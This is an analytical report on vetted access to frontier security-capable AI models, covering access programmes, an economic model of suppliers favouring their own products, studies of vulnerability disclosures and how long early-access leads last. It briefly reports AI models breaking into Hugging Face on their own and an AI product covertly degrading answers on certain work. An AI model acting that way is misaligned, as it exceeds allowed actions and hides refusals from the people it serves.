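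Access limited to internal use can still be commercially useful. Escape, a small security vendor, says its place in Anthropic's programme is for its research and engineering teams, whose work feeds its commercial testing product, Cascade. Cascade divides its tasks among models from several suppliers and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This also makes a suspension by any one supplier less damaging. However, Escape is advertising its own admission, and firms that Anthropic turned down have little reason to publicise their rejection.

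### Waiting, proof and someone to call

Approval for client work takes longer because it comes in two stages. A testing firm must first qualify for internal use, which takes two weeks for Red Team Access if Anthropic meets its target. It can then apply for approval to serve clients, which takes about another week for each service. A bank that tests its own systems can start after the first stage. Using Mythos through an outside cloud provider adds about five business days for either of them. OpenAI's onboarding guide gives no target for a decision. While a testing firm waits about three weeks for Anthropic's approval, a client with an urgent problem can hire a competitor that already has access.

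A new firm also has less evidence to offer. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Someone who has done years of good but confidential work for a former employer may have little else. Even an applicant who provides all the listed evidence has no guarantee of approval.

In October Anthropic gave some general reasons why it might refuse an organisation, such as the legal environment where the organisation operates and the risk that it would pass the capability on, but did not say how much risk was too much. Some vagueness is sensible, since a fraudster who knew exactly what reviewers wanted could supply it. But it also makes applying more expensive for honest organisations, which may spend money preparing and still be refused. If the five-person firm had to spend its $60,000 before applying and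 had an even chance of approval, its expected cost per approval would be $120,000. A refused firm would still get some value from better security, but little from its legal fees.

Large customers often have a person to call when something goes wrong. OpenAI tells organisations with missing controls or an apparent mistake about eligibility to contact their own account team, while individuals go to general support. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, support cannot override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it.

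### Identity checks that honest applicants fail

Vetting can be quick for a person working alone. AppSec Santa (2026), an independent security publication, reported in the spring that its writer got access through Anthropic's older verification scheme within three hours. That is a small burden, and few large companies could get a contract through their own legal department as quickly.

OpenAI asks more of individuals. Besides the hardware-backed passkey, they need a paid plan and stricter account security before they can start the identity check. The passkey must be on an approved physical key rather than a phone, and OpenAI rejects two named models of key. The programme is also unavailable in some regions, even to well-qualified applicants.

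Some applicants then get stuck. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one person wrote that they had been a member since April through a work account that could not use the stricter security settings. Support suggested a personal account. The person made one and completed the identity check, but was told that either OpenAI could not verify them or the account was ineligible. A second applicant recorded the web traffic during a similar attempt and found that OpenAI's system marked the account as eligible but the verification as failed. Support told this applicant that they could not retry or appeal. Neither report proves that OpenAI made a mistake, and the second applicant noted that completing the form is not the same as passing.

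OpenAI admitted a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and apologised. It told those users to reapply under the current rules but did not promise that they would regain access. A user in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* described losing access a day after approval, though it is unclear whether the same fault was responsible.

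Similar problems occur in OpenAI's verification of organisations, which is not specific to security work. *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch* reports that a staff member started the check but the firm's legal representative showed the identity document. The faces did not match, and none of the firm's account owners could try again. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, Chenchaohsun asked to try again with a passport after a problem with the language of the first document. OpenAI lists ordinary causes of failure, including blurred or expired documents and details that do not match official records.

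Forum posts cannot show how often honest applicants fail, because people who pass have no reason to complain. But the consequences of failing differ with an organisation's size. Organisations have their own route into Daybreak, so their employees do not each have to meet OpenAI's security-key rules for individuals. A researcher working alone who fails the individual check has no administrator to enrol them another way.

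## When does an AI company gain by keeping its best model from competitors?

A security start-up that asks Anthropic for permission to serve clients with Claude is asking a competitor, because Anthropic sells its own Claude Security scans to companies that might otherwise have hired the start-up. AI companies have the same conflict of interest outside security. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and an office tool, Claude Cowork, and OpenAI has been buying application developers in programming, personal finance and health. Brookings cites an estimate that firms paid more than $37 billion for access to AI models in 2025, triple the 2024 figure.

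Economists have long studied when a supplier profits from treating competitors badly. Their work helps identify which restrictions a developer would want even if its model were harmless.

### Raising rivals' costs

In the 1980s Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed how a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs. Driving out competitors with very low prices means losing money until they leave. But if a firm controls something its competitors need, it can instead make that input worse or more expensive, and some of their customers will move to its own product. According to Besanson, later economists found that this tactic can be profitable even when competitors could manage without the input.

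The competitors are also customers, and they stop paying if a supplier treats them badly enough. Besanson's economic model compares what a supplier gains from favouring its own application with what it loses in access fees.

### How the model works

The supplier sells access to AI models and runs one application of its own. Several independent developers, whom Besanson calls rivals, each buy access to run a competing application. The supplier first sets the price of access and decides how good a service to give itself and each rival. The rivals then decide whether to enter the market. Those that enter invest in their applications and set prices, and customers choose among the applications.

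Service here means such things as speed, reliability, available features and how much text the AI model accepts at once. It affects an application's quality through this equation:

$$Q_i = \alpha q_i + (1-\alpha)e_i$$

$Q_i$ is the quality that customers see in application $i$. The service that the application gets from the supplier is $q_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer's effort on the application is $e_i$. The weight $\alpha$ is the share of quality that comes from the supplier's service.

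Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6, and a rival gets service of 0.5 and puts in effort of 0.8. The quality of its application is then 0.62. If the supplier cuts the service to 0.3, quality falls to 0.50, and the rival would have to raise its effort to 1.1 to make up the loss. Besanson finds that the rival would probably invest less instead, because each improvement earns less when it has fewer customers, and its application would then get even worse.

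The supplier does best by giving rivals worse service than it gives itself when

$$\alpha\, m_U\, s_U\,[(1-s_U)+s] > \frac{p\,\rho\,\eta}{q}$$

The left side is the company's gain from favouring its own application, and the right side is the access revenue it could lose when rivals respond to worse service. The symbols have the following meanings, with illustrative values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
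|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Share of an application's quality that comes from the supplier's service | 0.6 |
| $m_U$ | Supplier's margin on its own application (price minus cost) | 1 |
| $s_U$ | Market share of the supplier's application | 0.3 |
| $s$ | Market share of each rival | 0.1 |
| $p$ | Price a rival pays for access | 0.2 |
| $\rho$ | Probability that a rival enters the market | 0.5 |
| $\eta$ | Entry elasticity: the percentage rise in that probability when service improves by 1% | 0.5 |
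| $q$ | Quality of the service that rivals get | 0.5 |

The gain is 0.6 × 1 × 0.3 × (0.7 + 0.1), or 0.144. The lost revenue is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 0.10, so unequal service is profitable. If rivals are twice as quick to leave, with an elasticity of 1, the lost revenue is 0.20, which exceeds the gain.

The market shares and the rivals' service quality are equilibrium values, meaning they depend on how everyone in the market has responded to everyone else. Putting numbers into the condition shows whether it holds for those numbers but does not solve the model. In the second case, the supplier would improve its rivals' service, but the lost-revenue term would shrink as $q$ rose, and the supplier might still stop a little short of equal treatment.

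A supplier that gives rivals worse service is also not necessarily trying to harm them. Of the 0.144, the supplier gets 0.126 from improving its own application and only 0.018 from customers who leave a rival because the rival's service is worse. An outsider who measured the gap in service could tell that the supplier favoured itself, but not that it intended to harm anyone.

With these values, whether a supplier gains by keeping its best model from competitors depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 0.72. Besanson tests his results with elasticities from 0.2 to 0.8 and has no data to narrow that range, so the same supplier could gain or lose. The elasticity also combines several responses that a fuller model would separate. A rival may close, move to another supplier, or split its work among several suppliers, as Escape does with its testing product.

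### Which companies have the incentive

Besanson applied the model to the main suppliers as of April 2026. On his assumptions, the gap between a supplier's own service and its rivals' would be about 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Much of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic comes from how they earn their money, because a company that depends on access fees has more to lose by offending the firms that pay them. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and from developers who pay for access, whereas about 66% of OpenAI's came from ChatGPT subscriptions.

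In programming tools, however, Anthropic competes with Cursor, Windsurf and Replit, which all build on its models. Its own tool, Claude Code, launched in May 2025. By February 2026 it was earning at a rate of $2.5 billion a year and had 54% of its market, by the estimates Besanson uses. Besanson recommends watching this market but in April knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than its competitors.

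Besanson calculated these gaps rather than measuring them, and he assigned several of the inputs, including $\alpha$, by judgement. He calls the result a comparative map of risk. Nobody had systematically measured service gaps in public data when he wrote. The ranking of companies is more useful than the numbers, and it depends mainly on margins and the number of products each company owns.

The gain also depends on when a supplier starts treating rivals worse. Competition officials warn of suppliers that are "open early" and "closed late", according to a companion paper by Besanson and M. Celani. Such a supplier treats rivals as equals while they build their products around its service. Once leaving has become expensive, it can worsen the service until they are barely better off staying. This works less well if a rival uses software that can send each request to any of several suppliers.

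### A model that rivals cannot buy

In the cases so far, rivals use the same AI model as the supplier's own application but get worse service. A supplier can also keep a better model from them altogether. Besanson models this with the tier gap, τ (tau), between the restricted model and the best public one, and the share of paying customers without access, κ (kappa). The supplier's gain is zero if either measure is zero, and otherwise it rises with both.

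He expects these gains to last longer than gains from giving competitors worse service. Firms that get slow service from one supplier can switch to a faster one, so competition reduces the supplier's advantage over time. But if a supplier has the only model that can do a task, its advantage lasts until it chooses to release the model.

That argument assumes there is only one supplier, which is the model's biggest simplification. If another developer sold a comparable AI model to anyone who wanted it, the advantage would end whatever Anthropic did. But OpenAI also restricts its most capable security models. A start-up that both companies turn down cannot simply switch, so treating them as a single supplier is less unrealistic in security than in most other markets.

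The tier gap also depends on the task. The release of Fable 5 closed most of the gap after two months for firms writing ordinary software, but much of it remained for firms that test other people's systems, because Fable's safeguards applied to the requests that mattered most to them.

An AI company can profit from excluding a rival only if it sells something the rival's customers could buy instead. In April, Besanson scored Anthropic's expansion into security products at 0.30, compared with 0.92 for Google across its whole business. Excluding a security vendor from Glasswing would have brought Anthropic few customers at that time. Its motive to exclude rivals has grown since it started selling Mythos scans, although it has also admitted many more users over the same period.

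A restriction can serve the public and still be profitable. Besanson's appendix takes into account the damage that unrestricted release would cause and the fraction of it that the restriction prevents. If both are large, society gains from the restriction despite the harm to competition. He would presume a restriction legitimate if the supplier met certain disclosure and access duties. He judged that Glasswing met them in April.

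### Cut-offs in 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to two Claude models after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, a programming tool. This was the first well-documented dispute of this kind, and it had nothing to do with safety. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. He also cited a shortage of computing power. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of short notice and said his company had wanted to pay for the full capacity, according to The American Bazaar.

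Two months later, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own API access to Claude. It had learned that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, and its terms forbid customers to build competing products with Claude or train competing models on it. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) describes the work as testing GPT-5. OpenAI said its use was standard in the industry and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. According to The American Bazaar, Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Anthropic could therefore separate the uses it considered competitive from those it wanted to encourage.

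Besanson's model does not explain these cases well. Its lost-revenue term grows without limit as the rivals' service quality approaches zero, if the other values stay fixed, so the model predicts poor service but never a complete refusal. The rivals in the model also make applications, whereas Anthropic's concern in both disputes was OpenAI, which competes with it to build models. A supplier may accept losing a good customer to avoid helping a competitor that builds models.

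### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor was once the dominant AI programming tool. Peers observed in *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI* that by the spring of 2026 Cursor faced much tougher competition from its own suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters.

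Two weeks after SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor closed, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its coming model, Astra. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives mostly contractual reasons. OpenAI said that Musk's companies had broken agreements before, that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms, and that its contract with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI also made a safety argument, that more capable models made it more accountable for how customers used them.

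The market research firm IDC (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. The effect would probably have been modest. In *The Price of Entry to the Frontier*, the investor Tunguz (2026) reports that Cursor said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic. A cut-off would therefore have done little damage to Cursor or to OpenAI's revenue. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts.

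OpenAI never cut Cursor off. It extended the November deadline and on 2 December announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the deal includes Astra and stronger protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output. OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies. The deal fits the reasons OpenAI gave in August, since better protections would ease a real worry about misuse, but it also fits a commercial negotiation in which threatening to withdraw its models won OpenAI better terms.

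Anthropic's treatment of Cursor is harder to reconcile with a fixed policy on competitors. Anthropic had restricted Windsurf because a rival developer was about to buy it. But when SpaceX, also a rival developer, bought Cursor, Anthropic increased Cursor's allocation of Claude on the day of OpenAI's notice. According to IDC, Anthropic did this because it uses SpaceX's computing power and did not want to endanger that supply. If IDC is right, a competitor's treatment depended partly on what its owner could offer in return, and small start-ups do not have data centres to bargain with.

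### Limits on building AI with Fable

The safety and commercial reasons are hardest to separate in Anthropic's limits on using Fable 5 to build frontier models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original wording, which combined the two. Anthropic first cited recent models' ability to speed up their own development. It then noted that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and said that enforcement would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms."

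The limits were hidden at first and weakened Fable's answers by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model. In the later, visible version, Fable either refused openly or passed the request to a weaker model. Both versions limited what customers could build.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). He argued that AI development would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the policy to Microsoft banning developers from using Windows to write programs that compete with Microsoft's.

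The Windows comparison does not answer the safety argument, because nobody fears that a word processor will help someone build a dangerous one faster. Howard's objection is stronger. Anthropic can reply that it worries about developers with weaker safeguards than its own, but then a competitor with good safeguards should be able to qualify for access, as a vetted security team can. The contractual ban Anthropic cited covers competing models in general, however careful their makers are. On this evidence, the rule looks at least partly commercial, although a safety worry may well have prompted the effort to enforce it.

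### What withholding costs

A developer that withholds its best model also gives up sales. Using an outside estimate, Besanson puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in March at $30 billion. If 80% of that came from businesses and developers, they were paying about $2 billion a month. If putting Mythos Preview on general sale would have raised this by 10%, withholding it for the two months before Fable 5 appeared cost Anthropic about $400 million in sales. The 10% is illustrative, but even a small increase in spending by 300,000 business customers would have been worth a lot.

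Most of those customers do not compete with Anthropic. Keeping a model from all of them to handicap a few makers of programming or security tools would cost Anthropic a lot of revenue, and two of the strongest competitors, Google and Microsoft, had access anyway. The limits on building AI with Fable cost far less, because Anthropic expected them to affect very little traffic, much of it presumably from people whose work could compete with its own. By this test, those limits deserve more suspicion than Glasswing does, even though Glasswing excluded many more firms.

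The cost of withholding a model also depends on whether the developer has computing power to spare. If its chips are already busy, it can serve a new customer only by serving someone else less, so refusing the new customer loses it only the difference between what the two would pay. Anthropic may have lost very little by turning down Windsurf if other customers were waiting for the same capacity. A shortage of chips also gives a supplier an innocent reason to refuse a competitor.

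## Has early access given admitted firms a measurable and lasting advantage?

Firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found and published many more flaws in their own software than firms without it. Nobody has yet shown that this won them customers. Outsiders waited two to six months for a similar model, depending on what they wanted it for.

### Counting flaws before and after

The best evidence comes from public records of software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, collected all 176,384 flaws published with a CVE number between January 2024 and October 2026 and added 720 that appeared only in China's national database. He assigned each flaw to the firm whose product it affected, so a flaw that Google's researchers found in another company's product counted as that company's.

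Mosk's admitted group was 13 firms: Anthropic, its 11 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. He mainly compared them with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of cheap home routers. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could have joined Glasswing later. He could not be sure of that for American or European firms.

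He then asked how much more the admitted firms' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' did, from October 2025 to September 2026, using this equation:

$$\log(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,(\text{Glasswing}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$N_{it}$ is the number of flaws that firm $i$ published in month $t$. $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and $\delta_t$ accounts for anything that affected all firms in the same month. $\text{Glasswing}_i \times \text{Post}_t$ equals 1 for an admitted firm once it has access and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what the other terms don't explain. $\beta$ is therefore the extra growth among admitted firms.

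Mosk estimates $\beta$ at 0.784. Since $e^{0.784}$ is about 2.19, the admitted firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. The admitted firms had averaged 29 flaws a month each, so this is about 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without an account roughly doubled.

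The extra flaws were probably newly discovered rather than from a backlog. A vendor usually reserves a CVE number when it confirms a flaw, and the median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws that firms credited to their own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32. Mosk also tested a false launch date one year earlier and found no effect. The two groups had not diverged significantly in the months before access, although the monthly estimates are noisy.

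Microsoft and Google accounted for about two-thirds of the flaws that admitted firms published from June to September, up from about half before the launch. The Linux Foundation's count barely changed, and JPMorganChase published none at any point. The estimate stays large when Mosk leaves out any one firm, but a typical admitted firm gained much less in absolute numbers than Google did.

### How much of the rise came from restricted access?

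Unlike Huawei, a start-up in Berlin or Boston that Anthropic left out of Glasswing could still buy Anthropic's public models, including Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The 120% figure therefore overstates what such a firm missed, and Mosk's other comparisons are more relevant to it.

| Admitted firms compared with | Period | Extra growth in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
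| Chinese and Russian firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
| 27 well-known Chinese technology firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90% |
| Chinese firms, with the period since Opus 4.6 separated out | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40% |

Adding Russia changes nothing because its firms publish so little. Nine of them contributed ten flaws between them.

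The 63% comes from an attempt to separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of Opus 4.6. In that analysis, the admitted firms' disclosures also rose by about 57% from February onwards, which Mosk attributes to Opus 4.6, the public model. The split is rough because launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so the 57% probably includes some of its effect.

The comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms bears most directly on entrenchment, but it gives the weakest result. Those firms include Oracle, Adobe, Intel, nine security vendors and five banks. The estimated increase is 40%, with a margin of error from a slight fall to a doubling. However, a test better suited to so few admitted firms indicates that chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

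The true figure may be higher. Mosk ended this comparison in May, before Anthropic admitted another 150 organisations, so it covers only two months after the launch. The gap with Chinese firms was also modest in those months and widened later. Some of the 26 may have been among the unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted in April. American Banker reported that four of the five banks in the group were testing or examining the model. Those banks published no flaws in the period, but a software company in the group with undisclosed access would make Glasswing's effect look smaller than it was.

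Oracle is the most striking case among the 26. It published about 28 flaws a month before the launch, 67 a month in April and May, and 719 a month from June to September, more than Microsoft or Google. Whether Anthropic admitted Oracle in June or Oracle used other tools, missing the April launch did not leave it behind for long. But most of the 26 had no such surge, and Oracle has engineers and money that a small firm lacks.

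The research group Epoch AI counted serious flaws at 21 large organisations and found the same surge. The organisations published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before the Mythos announcement. The count is good evidence that AI changed how flaws are found, but weak evidence about early access, because it has no comparison group and mixes launch partners such as Apple with non-partners such as Samsung and SAP. Oracle releases its fixes in large batches, and a single batch could move a monthly total. Epoch AI also warns that more people may simply have become interested in looking for bugs.

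The admitted firms may have found more flaws than the published counts show. Anthropic called published flaws a lagging indicator because partners withhold the details until users have the fix. Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, whereas Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms.

Finding a flaw does little for a firm's security until someone repairs it. Mosk found no sign that vendors became slower to fix flaws that outsiders reported. But Techzine reported in May that developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws found with Mythos that had reached the disclosure stage, and that some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. If repair is the bottleneck, a company with thousands of engineers gets more out of the model than a company with five, even when both have access.

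### Outside researchers moved elsewhere

Big software companies pay outside researchers who report flaws in their products. None of these researchers had access to Mythos Preview, and from April those who searched Microsoft's or Apple's code were competing with internal teams that had it.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024 and measured how much of each person's work that year was on the admitted firms' code. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than one who had never worked on it. The same researcher reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese firms and was just as likely to stay active.

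The 57% fall is small in absolute terms because most researchers find few flaws. For the 981 people who had done more than half their work on the admitted firms' code, it amounts to each person finding about one fewer flaw there every two years. Some of the fall may also continue a decline that began in 2025.

In total, outsiders' reports to the admitted firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no credits in 2024. Newcomers were therefore entering this work while some established researchers moved away. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that restricted access simply shuts newcomers out, though many of them may have been using public AI models that made the work easier.

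Mosk's data do not include income. A researcher might report more flaws but earn less if other vendors pay smaller rewards or the price per flaw falls. Mosk notes that companies have been repricing their rewards, which suggests that returns fell. Firms outside Glasswing got more attention from skilled researchers, which partly made up for not having the model.

### What happened to attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the admitted firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the lower share is not evidence of greater safety. For example, if a firm publishes 200 flaws instead of 100 and attackers still exploit two, the share halves but its customers suffer as many attacks as before.

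Mosk treats the decline as suggestive. In the comparison with the 26 large firms, the one-month fall is not statistically significant, but the three-month fall, again about two-thirds, is. His counts rule out a doubling of attacks on the admitted firms but not a moderate change in either direction. Attacks between April and September also relied largely on flaws that attackers had discovered before the launch, so any real protection would show up later.

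Outsiders also benefited from the repairs. The security teams of free operating systems such as Debian and Ubuntu, which include code from the admitted firms, had no access to Mythos Preview. They still passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day.

### Could outsiders do the same work with cheaper models?

Days after the launch, the security start-up Aisle argued that the restricted model was less special than Anthropic's announcement implied. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models he tried found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, compared with $25 for input to Mythos Preview.

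The models' results differed more on the harder cases. Only one model fully worked out the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and another declared the same code safe. At a reader's suggestion, Fort also ran the repaired FreeBSD code through six models three times each, and they raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, critics focused on those false alarms and on the models being given the code in isolation, since finding one bad function among a million lines is much harder than judging one that someone has already picked out.

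Fort concedes that he did not let the models search a whole program or use tools, and that some prompts contained hints. He argues that a well-designed system narrows the search before it queries a model, and that this system matters more than the model. Aisle sells such a system, so it had a commercial reason to make this argument. It also had a record of finding flaws before Mythos Preview existed, including all 12 fixed in a single security release of OpenSSL, the encryption software.

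Mythos has a clearer advantage in turning a flaw into a working attack. None of Fort's models came up with the trick Mythos had used on FreeBSD, which was to split an attack too large for one message across 15 of them. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also show a gap. On ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well models build attacks, Mosk reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model in May and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, then the leading Chinese open-weight model.

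Those scores are consistent with Besanson's estimate of the tier gap, the share of Mythos Preview's capability that the best public model lacked, which he put at 25% to 40%. GPT-5.5 scored 16.5 points below Mythos Preview's 57.2, a gap of 29%. A firm that wanted to repair its own code could do much of the work with public models and a good engineer, but a firm that sold simulated attacks was at a greater disadvantage because Mythos Preview's lead was largest in building attacks.

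### Did access win customers?

Mosk compares firms in different countries, and all his admitted firms are large or well known. He doesn't compare a small firm that was admitted with one that wasn't. He also measures security, not market share, prices or the number of new companies, so a doubling of disclosures doesn't show whether or how competition changed.

Security vendors sold more after April. Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave* quotes executives who credited Mythos on their second-quarter earnings calls. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike, a launch partner, mentioned it 11 times. Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks, also a launch partner, said chief executives had ignored him on security for eight years and now all wanted to talk about it.

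But vendors that Anthropic had not named as partners benefited too. Elastic's chief executive described the same worried customers, and SentinelOne's finance chief said the shift was helping her company. All of them were selling protection against Mythos and similar models. A vendor can profit from fear of a model without having access to it. Other events also frightened customers, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face and the spread of capable open-weight models. Executives on earnings calls also have an incentive to describe demand as strong.

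Share prices would be just as hard to interpret. A rise at CrowdStrike might mean investors expected early access to help it win business from competitors, or only that they expected everyone to spend more on security. A useful test would compare the growth of admitted and excluded vendors of similar size before and after April. It would need several quarters of data, because SentinelOne's finance chief expected customers' budgets to take that long to change.

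Aisle's experience is one small piece of evidence about start-ups. The company was not a launch partner, but through the summer it continued to publish serious flaws it had found, including six in FFmpeg, where Mythos had already found one of its best-known flaws. In October Aisle announced that it was joining Cohere, an AI developer. Being left out in April did not cause the company to fail, but it already had customers and a reputation when Mythos appeared, which a firm founded in May would not have had.

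### How long the lead lasted

Launch partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April, so their head start was about a month longer than each interval below.

| What outsiders could get | Date | Time after 7 April | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 16 days | Weaker at building attacks; public version restricts risky security work |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 9 weeks | Passes risky security requests to a weaker model |
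| Mythos 5 scans of their own code | August | About 4 months | Enterprise customers only; no direct use of the model |
| A newer Mythos model for defence | 6 October | 6 months | Vetting required |

In June, Anthropic's head of product management told Axios that there was no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users, and doing so took four months. Admitted firms' lead briefly grew at the end of the June suspension, when more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back before the public got Fable, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

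In the other restricted launch on record, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to some customers in June. The public had the model by the end of November, so those customers had a lead of five months at most.

In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. That period runs from December 2026 to June 2027, so it is too early to judge the whole forecast. OpenAI probably had a model that capable sooner. In July, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face on their own, using at least three previously unknown flaws.

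Open-weight models matter most for excluded firms, because no supplier can withhold them. At security work, these models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6 from February, but on long simulated attacks it only matched a model from the previous November.

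A lag of 4 to 7 months from April would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November. AISI cautions against that calculation because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. Alex Stamos, a security executive, had similarly guessed in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that defenders had "something like six months".

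By August, British and American government testers had examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, it was the best open-weight model yet at security work but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Those models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, well above the 57.2 that Mosk gives for Mythos Preview, although the two tests may have differed in detail. Kimi K3 may therefore have been closer to the model that launch partners received in April than to the ones they were using by August. Arora told investors that open models could already compete with Mythos, but the government test is better evidence because his company sells protection against such models.

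When an unrestricted equivalent arrives, attackers will get it on the same day as the excluded firms. By then, launch partners will have had months to repair their products, while a firm that could use neither Mythos nor the vetted programmes will only be starting its repairs.

### How a short lead could persist

Glasswing members gained experience that a late entrant can't buy. They learned how to run the model on a large program, sort its reports and release fixes, and they shared what worked with one another. If Fort is right that the system around the model matters more than the model, those months of practice could be worth more than the access itself. Some of this experience spreads beyond the members, because Anthropic offers the tools it built for Glasswing to trusted security teams on request and engineers change jobs.

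Early users also collect data on the model's mistakes. A security vendor that has run thousands of scans knows which of the model's warnings tend to be false, and it can use this to make its product more accurate. A competitor with the same model but no past scans will at first give its customers more false warnings to check. This advantage probably fades with each new model, because the mistakes change.

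Long contracts could make a lead of months last for years. Suppose companies buy security software on three-year contracts with evenly spread renewal dates. One-sixth of customers would then choose a supplier during a six-month lead. If early access helps admitted vendors win an extra 10% of those customers, they make a modest gain of about 1.7% of the market and keep it for up to three years. But if the same vendors get every new model first and are always ahead when contracts come up for renewal, they eventually gain the full 10% and hold it for as long as the pattern continues. Alarm over Mythos may also have led some customers to sign early, which would make even a single lead more valuable.

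Early access may also help a firm's reputation. Arora said that chief executives were asking how they could get access to Mythos, and a launch partner could respond by offering its own services. A buyer who can't judge the quality of a security product may take Anthropic's choice of partners as an endorsement, and may remember the list long after access has widened.

No one has yet measured any of these effects in AI. Mosk's estimates do not fade between June and September, but they cannot show whether an early advantage lasts after other firms gain access, because the Chinese firms he studied never gained it. Testing that would require data on whether firms that joined late caught up.

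### If the best models stay inside the company

Developers might stop releasing their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November and based on more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Neither company announced such a policy. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

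Under such a policy, Glasswing's members would lose their privileged position. JPMorganChase would have the same public models as a five-person consultancy, so small firms would no longer fall behind large customers. Only the developer would have an advantage, and firms of every size could fall behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

How far outsiders fell behind would depend on what the developers sold. According to Mills, developers could give outsiders the benefit of the strongest models through products for business, science and mathematics. Anthropic's Mythos scans already work this way. A firm with a competing product, whether a start-up or a large software company, would then face a developer whose main tool was not for sale to anyone. Better vetting would not help, because there would be no access to apply for.

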